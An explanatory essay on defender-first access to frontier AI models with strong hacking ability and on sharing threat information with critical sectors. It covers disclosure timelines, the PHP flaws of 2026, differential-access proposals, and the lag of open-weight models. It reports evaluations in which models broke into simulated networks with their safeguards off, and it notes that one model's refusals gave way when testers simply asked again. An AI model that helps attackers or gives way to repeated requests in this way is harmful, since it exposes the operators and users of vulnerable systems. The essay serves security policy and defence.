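# Defender-First Access to Advanced AI and Threat-Information Sharing with Critical Sectors

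## What defender-first access and threat-information sharing are

Defender-first access means giving people who protect computer systems access to an AI model, or to a less restricted version of it, before the public or instead of the public. Threat-information sharing is the older practice of companies and governments telling one another about attackers and software weaknesses. Both serve defenders, meaning any person or organisation that protects systems it owns, maintains or has permission to test.

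The two practices came together in 2026 because frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) had become very good at finding flaws in software. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial meant to spare trusted security workers some of the restrictions placed on other users. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners with early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. Most of the public evidence on such arrangements concerns cybersecurity and comes from the United States, so it supports fewer conclusions about other countries and other dangers.

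### The life of a flaw

Suppose that thousands of organisations, including a bank and a water utility, use the same free program to receive files over the internet. The program reserves memory for a 255-character file name but never checks the name's length. When a longer name arrives, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the machine run their commands. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Flaws like this one turn up constantly in real software.

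*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides what happens next into phases that run from discovery through reporting, validation and remediation to public awareness and deployment. In the invented case, a researcher asks an AI model to read the program's code, and the model points to the file name.

Someone then has to check each finding, because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist or overrate the severity of real ones. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. About nine in ten were real flaws, but only 62% deserved the rating. Software maintainers then repeat the check. Volunteers and paid contractors share this work at PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites.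 *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the report gets a verdict. Anthropic's update describes maintainers receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports, which take time to rule out.

The researcher begins coordinated disclosure by sending her report privately to the people who maintain the program and can fix the flaw. The public learns of it only after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* also includes passing the information among everyone with a stake in it, which CERT/CC has done since 1988. The deadline is a compromise, because without one a software maker could leave a flaw open for years without harming its reputation, while immediate publication would give attackers the details before anyone had a remedy. By convention, the limit has been 90 days, or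 about 45 days after the fix if the fix comes sooner.

Suppose the maintainers release a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, on day 40. In this example, the patch is a single line that checks the length of the file name. Patches are often harder to write, because a change deep inside a program can break other software that relies on it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

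A patch provides no protection until users install it. A bank might update its machines overnight, while a water utility that runs the same program on a computer connected to its pumps might wait three months for a planned shutdown. The utility's computer is part of its operational technology. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, applies the term to programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, such as industrial controls and building automation. The utility is also critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes the definition Congress adopted in 2001, which covers physical and virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

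### The interval in which an attacker can strike

If a criminal finds the same flaw on day 20, he has 21 days to attack the bank and about 110 to attack the utility. No patch exists for the first 20 of those days. Security researchers call the remaining exposure the patch gap, the time between when a fix is released and when the user installs it.

Releasing a patch also helps criminals who hadn't found the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see where to look. That comparison used to take skill and time. Project Zero, Google's team of researchers who look for security flaws, used to give users 30 extra days to install a patch before publishing the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) withdrew those extra days, arguing that AI has made the comparison almost instant. It now treats the assumption that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon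 as its patch is released as reasonable, if imperfect.

Attackers were getting faster before AI could explain it. Google's threat analysts measure how long after a patch is released exploitation begins. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. The figure covers only flaws that were exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for months could lower it substantially. It also doesn't measure AI's effect. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

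PHP gave a public example of the whole cycle in October 2026. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that could let an attacker with no account on a server run code there. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) recounts that auditors had raised one of them in 2024, but the security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

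The maintainers prepared a patch under embargo, an agreement among the informed parties to keep quiet until a set date. The embargo held until about two days before the release. Rumours spread on social media, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. The foundation says that Chainguard, a firm that had received the patch early so that its customers could update promptly, then published it hours before everyone else had it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) adds that Amazon had recorded an attempted exploit four days before the patch. That was before the rumours, so either someone had found a flaw independently or the information had leaked earlier than the foundation knew.

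Installing the patch did not go smoothly either. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The patch covered only versions the PHP project still supports. The malware-analysis service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the patch. Researchers at Cisco thought about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that the October fix had been incomplete and that PHP had issued another.

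The 90-day disclosure limit was based on the assumption that several parties would not find the same flaw within months. Project Zero and Anthropic both cited such rediscovery when they shortened their deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lowers the limit to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The company keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and will negotiate over software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

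Shorter limits increase the risk that a flaw's details will be published before a patch is available. In the PHP case, the patch took 71 days from Calif's report, although the foundation's security staff had made it their top priority from the first day. Under a strict 30-day rule, the details would have come out on 10 September, about six weeks before the patch. Software makers raised this risk with Project Zero, so its researchers are lowering the limit in stages.

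### Why the same request can serve defence or attack

An AI model asked to "find vulnerabilities in this code" does the same work whoever is asking. It might find, for example, that the program never checks the length of a file name. The same finding can help a maintainer add the missing check or a criminal write an exploit.

A request for an exploit does not distinguish defenders from attackers either, since defenders often need one to show that a flaw is real and serious. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The purpose was defensive, and wolfSSL now has a patch, but an attacker could have used the same code to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website.

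Whether a request to test a program's security is legitimate depends on whether the person has permission and what they will do with the answer, and the conversation alone can't establish either. Anyone can write "my code", and having a copy proves little because open-source code is public. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with a nearly identical request and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work. If a developer judges such requests by wording alone, its model must either refuse them and deny maintainers a tool they need, or answer them and help attackers too.

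Some requests are clearly malicious, such as one to steal passwords. OpenAI trains its models to refuse these and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. For ambiguous requests, it considers who the user is. People who establish their identity and line of work can get a permissive model, which refuses fewer security requests than the public one. Identity is better evidence of intent than wording. Checking it reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't eliminate it, because a verified employee can turn dishonest or have their password stolen.

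### A model, a flaw, or knowledge of an attacker

"Sharing with defenders" can refer to quite different things, and the precautions that suit one of them may be useless for another.

Defenders need access to check code or guard networks, and the model's developer decides who gets it. The model usually stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests, so the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. If an outsider gets in through someone else's account, the damage lasts until the developer notices. A stolen copy of the model's trained parameters is far worse, because the thief can run it unsupervised and nobody can recall it. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters deliberately. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models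 like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without them would soon let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply.

When a model finds a software flaw, the first to know are whoever ran the model and then whoever receives the report. The software's maintainers need the details first because they can write the patch. Operators may also need a warning so that they can switch off the affected feature in the meantime. If the details leak early, every user of the software is exposed until they install a patch. Each additional party told about the flaw can protect its own customers sooner but could also leak the details, as the PHP maintainers discovered.

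Knowledge of attackers comes from those who have observed them: victims, security firms, intelligence agencies, and now AI developers whose models attackers have tried to use. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes several forms of this knowledge. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that suggests an intrusion, such as the network address of a machine that controls malicious software or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Descriptions of an attacker's methods go further, covering the attacker's usual tools and sequence of steps. Threat intelligence is information of this kind that analysts have combined and interpreted to help others make decisions.

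The attacker's next likely targets need this knowledge, and they are often organisations in the same industry with similar systems. A bank can avoid a break-in by blocking a hostile address that another bank has reported. But attackers can easily change the address, and Kutscher advises defenders to watch for unusual behaviour as well as fixed indicators such as addresses. If shared information leaks, attackers learn what defenders can see and change their methods sooner. A leak can also embarrass the victim who supplied the information or spoil a police investigation. Johnson and colleagues stress that the information is useful only to organisations equipped to act on it. This requirement is hardest on organisations with few technical staff.

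### Who can do what

CERT/CC staff sort the participants by role, as finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator or deployer, and one organisation may fill several. The main groups are these:

- AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, decide who may use their models and with which restrictions, and can see some of what attackers attempt with them.
- Software makers can patch the programs they sell, and in most cases nobody else can.
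- Volunteer maintainers do the same for open-source programs on which large companies depend, often in their spare time.
- Security firms look for flaws, verify other people's findings and investigate break-ins.
- Infrastructure operators can install a patch, or disconnect a machine that has none, but they depend on others to write it.
- Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are member bodies through which organisations, usually of one sector, exchange warnings.
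- Government agencies can issue public alerts and bring competitors to the same table. They also hold classified knowledge of attackers, much of which operators cannot use because their staff lack security clearances.

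## The argument for giving defenders a head start

A developer that cannot tell a maintainer's request from a criminal's can still choose who gets the model first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a strategy based on that choice. The strategy, which IAPS named differential access, is to shape who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS argues that developers have decided on access by asking how criminals might misuse a capability, and have rarely asked which defenders could safely use it. If developers refuse everyone, hostile states and criminals can still steal a model, build their own or wait for an open-weight one, and their targets will then have no experience with anything comparable. IAPS calls this an "offensive overhang".

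Giving defenders a head start resembles earlier proposals. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Society can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive even when it can't stop them. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up protective technologies, which he called defensive accelerationism. A model that finds software flaws doesn't fit either proposal neatly, because the same technology is both protective and dangerous, and its developer can only give it to some people before others.

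The delay is useful if society does something with it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares it to what other researchers call an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the IAPS report, caution that a buffer provides time but no plan for using it.

### How a developer would choose

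IAPS describes three approaches, with more restrictive ones for more capable models. Under Promote Access, the developer makes the model as widely available as it can, perhaps by publishing its parameters or subsidising its use. This approach suits models whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere.

Manage Access sorts users into tiers. In IAPS's example, makers of major operating systems and security products get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version that refuses to do either.

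Deny by Default applies to AI capabilities that would give a poorly funded hacker the power of a state, or let people find flaws too fast for coordinated disclosure to work. A handful of defenders get access, possibly under supervision. At the extreme, only the developer and governments have access.

A developer picks among these in six steps:

1. Assess the model's cyber abilities. IAPS borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, running from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5.
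2. Set a goal, such as removing vulnerabilities from widely used open-source code.
3. Rate the defenders who could serve that goal, by how securely they can use the model and how much depends on them.
4. Choose the approach.
5. Plan the organisational side, including partners, incentives and support.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and activity logs.

IAPS acknowledges that rating defenders creates a problem. Only more mature users get access to stronger models, so the best tools go to organisations that already have good security, while water utilities, schools and hospitals wait. In response, IAPS proposes favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.

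Four example schemes show the range of options. An accelerator would give security companies serving the energy sector early access and financial help. A dual-use authorisation would let vetted researchers, potentially tens of thousands, request exploits that are blocked in the public version. A "rapid response force" would bring together a small group of what IAPS calls keystone defenders, whose products or services many others rely on, to find flaws before software ships. For the most dangerous models, the owner would keep the model to itself and offer a service in which it attacks clients' systems as a hostile state might and reports what it finds to them.

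Two of these proposals soon had close counterparts. The 2025 report listed Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as candidates for the rapid response force, and all three became partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI's programme for trusted security workers resembles the dual-use authorisation.

### What has to be true

The case for a head start comes down to four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have capabilities comparable to the ones defenders are getting.
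2. The head start is long enough to use.
3. Defenders can turn access into installed fixes.
4. Access does not leak to attackers first.

The argument for giving defenders a head start depends on how far behind attackers are. Defenders would have no need to hurry if the gap were ten years, and would achieve almost nothing by hurrying if it were ten days. The argument works for gaps in between, so assessing it requires measuring the gap.

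### How fast attackers catch up

Attackers can run open-weight models unsupervised, so how far these models lag behind closed ones is a reasonable proxy for defenders' head start. It may overstate the head start, since attackers can also steal a closed model or misuse someone's account.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also ran models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.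 GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Built-in refusals hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model declined a task.

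These measurements could not settle how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, placed it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. In April, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

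Stamos may have been about right. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that the next Chinese release, GLM-5.3, crossed Mythos Preview's threshold. Its parameters seem to have been public by early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI rates the model lower. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be shortly before Mythos Preview if the September date is right. Either way, the head start on this model was probably nearer the bottom of Anthropic's range than the top. But Anthropic was forecasting the arrival of many such developers, so one early arrival does not refute its forecast.

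Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated networks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The institute then built Zero Energy, a hardened company network with no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the results, published on 1 December, in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

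The test network had no security staff to notice the intrusion, a set-up error gave the model extra help, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. The missing safeguards are a large caveat when judging the risk from the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but a much smaller one when planning a head start, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If the open-weight lag stays at four to seven months, a model with this ability and no supervision will arrive in the first half of 2027. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

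Models with comparable capabilities may not cause comparable harm. Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos Preview's parameters leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. Serious disclosures in October, including the PHP flaws, made him nervous about the claim, though he largely stood by it. He points to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to open the page. The lack of visible damage before October might mean that the danger was exaggerated, that defenders had used their months-long head start well, or that nobody had noticed the break-ins yet.

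### Nine months at a cloud service and a water utility

Whether a head start is long enough depends on who is using it. *Asymmetry by Design* gives a range of a few days to several months for installing a released patch. It puts the whole cycle at weeks or months when things go well and years when they don't. The illustrative calculation below tracks one flaw in each place and takes nine months, the middle of Anthropic's range, as 270 days. All the stage lengths are assumptions.

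| Stage | Cloud service | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 days | 60 days |
| Verify it | 10 days | 20 days |
| Write and test the patch | 14 days | 45 days |
| Install it everywhere | 3 days | 180 days |
| **Total** | **57 days** | **305 days** |
| **Margin within 270 days** | **213 days to spare** | **35 days too late** |

The cloud company wrote the software and runs it on its own machines, so it can install the patch as soon as it trusts the fix. The 14 days it takes to patch match the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The utility depends on its pump-controller supplier, which does the first three stages and has to test the patch on physical equipment. The utility then waits up to six months for a planned shutdown.

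Most of the difference comes from the utility's wait to shut down. If it could shut down within three months, it would finish on day 215, with 55 days to spare. A head start equal to the lag measured by the AI Security Institute would be shorter, at four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days. The cloud service would finish comfortably at either end of that range. With four months, attackers would catch up five days before the utility's supplier finished the patch. With seven, the utility would have 85 days to install it.

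The supplier also has to be among the organisations chosen for early access. Anthropic's first group of partners included few power and water organisations, and the company did not announce its expansion into those industries until June. A supplier that joins two months late has 210 of the 270 days left.

Because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, the utility becomes vulnerable on day 125, when its supplier publishes the fix, regardless of which models attackers have. If everyone had received the model on the same day, the utility would have been exposed for all 305 days. The head start cuts that to 180 days, and a two-year head start would not reduce it further. For the cloud service, exposure falls from 57 days to 3. After day 125, the utility needs some other protection, such as blocking outside connections to the controllers until the shutdown.

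Real defenders also have more than one flaw to fix. Suppose a supplier's model finds 50 flaws a month and its engineers can fix five. After nine months, the supplier has 405 unfixed flaws and a list of them that attackers would want to steal. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of security task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. At that rate, the length nearly quadruples in nine months, so defenders who clear one model's list will soon get a longer one from its successor.

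### Turning access into fixes

Anthropic reached a similar view from experience. By June it considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck, and said it would shift its support towards those tasks. Its partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check code before release. Checking new code is perhaps the best use of a head start, because preventing a flaw avoids every step in the table, but it does little for the controllers already attached to the pumps.

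Ee and Kraprayoon think hospitals, utilities and ports will not benefit from access alone. These organisations also need tools that fit their equipment and staff who can supervise those tools, and security companies see little profit in serving them. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would choose who needs help first, work with national laboratories to turn models into working products, and send engineers to install them. A small precedent is a US health research agency's programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

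Cost is another obstacle. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also doubt that hospitals and utilities most need help finding more flaws. Because these places run all day, patching everything would be disruptive, and it is often unnecessary. Advice on which flaws to fix first, or how to protect a machine that can't be patched, could be more useful. *Asymmetry by Design* also warns against using AI where ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication would be enough.

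Every organisation given access to a restricted model is another place from which that access could leak. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that such a model becomes a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and each partner. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in 2026 showed that this risk is real. A single stolen account doesn't necessarily end the defenders' head start, but the benefit of admitting each new partner has to outweigh the added risk.

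### The defenders who have to wait

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tiered access is counterproductive. Attackers will carry on regardless, it says, so banks and hospitals are exposed for every month they wait for the best tools. If a bank and a criminal have the same model, R Street expects the bank to win, because it can scan private source code that the criminal can't see, and each patch removes a flaw for good. R Street would let the market decide who gets frontier models.

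It also cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells help with fixing vulnerabilities. All eight of the cheap open-weight models tested recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so their task was much easier than searching the whole operating system for the flaw. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Aisle executive Jaya Baloo makes the related argument that limits on access can widen the gap between rich organisations and the rest. Aisle has a commercial interest in the question, but she may still be right.

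The bank is a convenient example because banks can patch quickly. If a criminal and a water utility get the same model on the same day, the figures above give the criminal 305 days to exploit a flaw before the utility patches it. Restriction leaves an excluded defender worse off only if attackers obtain a comparable model before that defender does. The defender may not need the model at all for software it shares with others. For example, a hospital gets a safer operating system when the maker finds and patches a flaw, even if the hospital never had access to the model.

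That reply is incomplete because nobody at Apple or the Linux Foundation will check the hospital's own code, or notice that an administrator left a database open to the internet. The excluded organisation loses time on these problems, and that becomes dangerous once attackers have a good open-weight model.

Aisle's result helps R Street less than it might seem to. If cheap open-weight models are as good as Mythos Preview, the hospital can use one today and loses little by not having access to Mythos Preview. If they aren't as good, restricting Mythos Preview keeps a better model from attackers. R Street's own figures suggest the truth is in between. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, the public Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. The best policy is therefore probably a short restriction with rapid expansion of access, and the dispute is over how quickly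 to expand it.

Ee and Kraprayoon concede that managed access divides organisations into haves and have-nots, delays useful products, and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. They defend it only as a complement to spreading defensive tools widely.

By August, the companies running the restricted programmes were calling for wider access. On the 27th, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to make security an immediate leadership priority, using cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. It asks governments to expand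 trusted access programmes faster and to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money. It asks AI companies to provide access, "significant funding" and hands-on help.

The letter accepts R Street's point that most defenders need more than they have, and Ee and Kraprayoon's point that access has to come with people and money, but it doesn't commit any signatory to a sum or a date. Many of the signatories also sell the models and security services it recommends, so its urgency is weak evidence about the threat. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have no such products to sell, and they had given a similar warning in June, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026): "The timeline is not years, it is months."

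### Whether the argument works for biology

Developers have begun to apply the same reasoning to disease. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI began sponsoring the use of GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-sciences model, by vetted outside developers (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the aim as giving an advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Selected US and allied government bodies can also apply. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on designing medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

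Knowledge of a threat leads less directly to a fix in biology than in software. Just Security argues that selective access is unusually well suited to cyber risks because people can use AI's discovery of flaws almost as readily for patching as for hacking. A developer who learns that a program never checks the length of a file name knows roughly what to change, whereas researchers who learn how someone might make a virus more dangerous still have to develop a vaccine.

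A vaccine also takes longer. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have one ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with roughly eleven months for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Manufacturers then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them. A head start is also harder to use because the 100 days begin only when someone identifies the pathogen. A software company can look for flaws in its own product before any attacker does, but a vaccine developer with nine months' early access may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

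Biological attackers need time to acquire materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as a model, so the lag of open-weight models probably understates the time defenders have. Defenders can also prepare without knowing the pathogen, by detecting outbreaks earlier, screening for dangerous material or planning measures that slow any infection. Early access seems most likely to help with this kind of work, which OpenAI's programme includes.

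Such defences take years to build and never remove a threat completely, the way a patch removes a software flaw. A developer could reasonably release a restricted cyber model once defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find. Biology has no similar point at which the danger has mostly passed, so the argument supports giving biodefenders access but gives little reason to expect that the same model will be safe to release to everyone else nine months later.

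## Earlier practice: telling selected defenders about software flaws before the public

Long before AI models could find flaws, software companies gave selected defenders a head start by telling them about individual flaws in confidence. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and many companies had to coordinate their patches. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls helping Kaminsky gather the companies and calls the effort the first attempt at disclosure on that scale. The companies wrote patches that did not immediately reveal the flaw, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public. Thirteen days after the patches came out, the security firm Matasano accidentally published the details.

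### Microsoft's advance warnings

Microsoft made the practice routine the same year through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The company releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and attackers study them to find the flaws they fix. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* explains that antivirus makers had to do the same analysis before they could protect their customers. Through MAPP, Microsoft tells them about the flaws before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks on machines whose owners haven't yet installed them.

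Microsoft sends members technical details, fingerprints of malicious files and, occasionally, a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw). Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, build their own protections from the material and report back 10 and 30 days after each release. Companies that sell attack tools can't join.

Microsoft gives more notice to members it trusts more. Companies legally required to report flaws to someone else get six hours and no proof of concept. Others get 24 hours, or five days once they have a record of building protections and sharing data. Microsoft invites a few highly trusted members to test the guidance. Warnings used to come earlier. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* quotes Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative as saying that in 2025 the first warnings arrived two weeks before the patches.

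### One proven leak and one suspected leak

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. Two days later the company learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) reported that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP members. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in the public version. He had given his code to the Zero Day Initiative, which denied leaking it. The public version also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used.

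In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, after an internal investigation found that the company had broken the non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Nobody has established DPTech's motive. The damage was limited because the code appeared after the patch, and Microsoft knew of no public version that could do more than crash a machine.

The evidence about 2025 is much weaker. That May, an entrant in a Berlin hacking contest demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and dates the first attempts to exploit them to 7 July, the day before Microsoft released the patch.

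Attackers then found a way around the patch. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the security firm Eye Security spotted large-scale attacks on 18 July and soon found dozens of compromised servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups among the attackers, along with a third China-based group that installed ransomware. China denied any involvement.

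Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers* quotes Childs telling The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere." He pointed out that the attackers had a working exploit the day before the patch and that it also got past the patch. They can't have learned of the flaws by studying the patch, but they could have found the flaws themselves or heard about the attack shown in Berlin. The timing is also weak evidence of a leak, because with three notices in two weeks, an attack in early July was bound to fall close to one of them. Microsoft investigated a possible leak and declined to say what it had found.

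Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft changed the rules in July. It quotes a spokesman as saying that the change covers members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China is one of those countries. The rule addresses a leak that requires no dishonest employee, since a company could give the details to a government that employs hackers simply by obeying its own country's law. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, are still on Microsoft's public list of members.

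### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Microsoft can patch its own software alone, but the processor flaws known as Meltdown and Spectre needed repairs from chip makers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud companies. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program can measure those traces and work out other programs' secrets, such as passwords. On a shared cloud server, one customer might have been able to read another's data.

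Google's Project Zero told chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors in June 2017, and university researchers found the same flaws independently. The companies needed longer than the 90 days Project Zero usually allows before publishing, and they eventually settled on 9 January 2018 for the announcement. Amazon, Microsoft and Google used the time to protect their cloud services.

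The US government was not in the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before any US agency. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. According to a Reuters report on the companies' letters, Intel had not analysed the risk to critical infrastructure because it did not think the flaws affected industrial control systems. CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures like this one, was also left out. It first advised the public that only replacing the processor would remove the problem completely, but soon recommended software updates instead.

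Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of Joyent, one of these companies, complained that others had had a six-month head start. Amazon announced on the first day that it had already protected nearly all of its cloud servers. Several of the excluded companies set up a shared chat channel to work out the repairs together.

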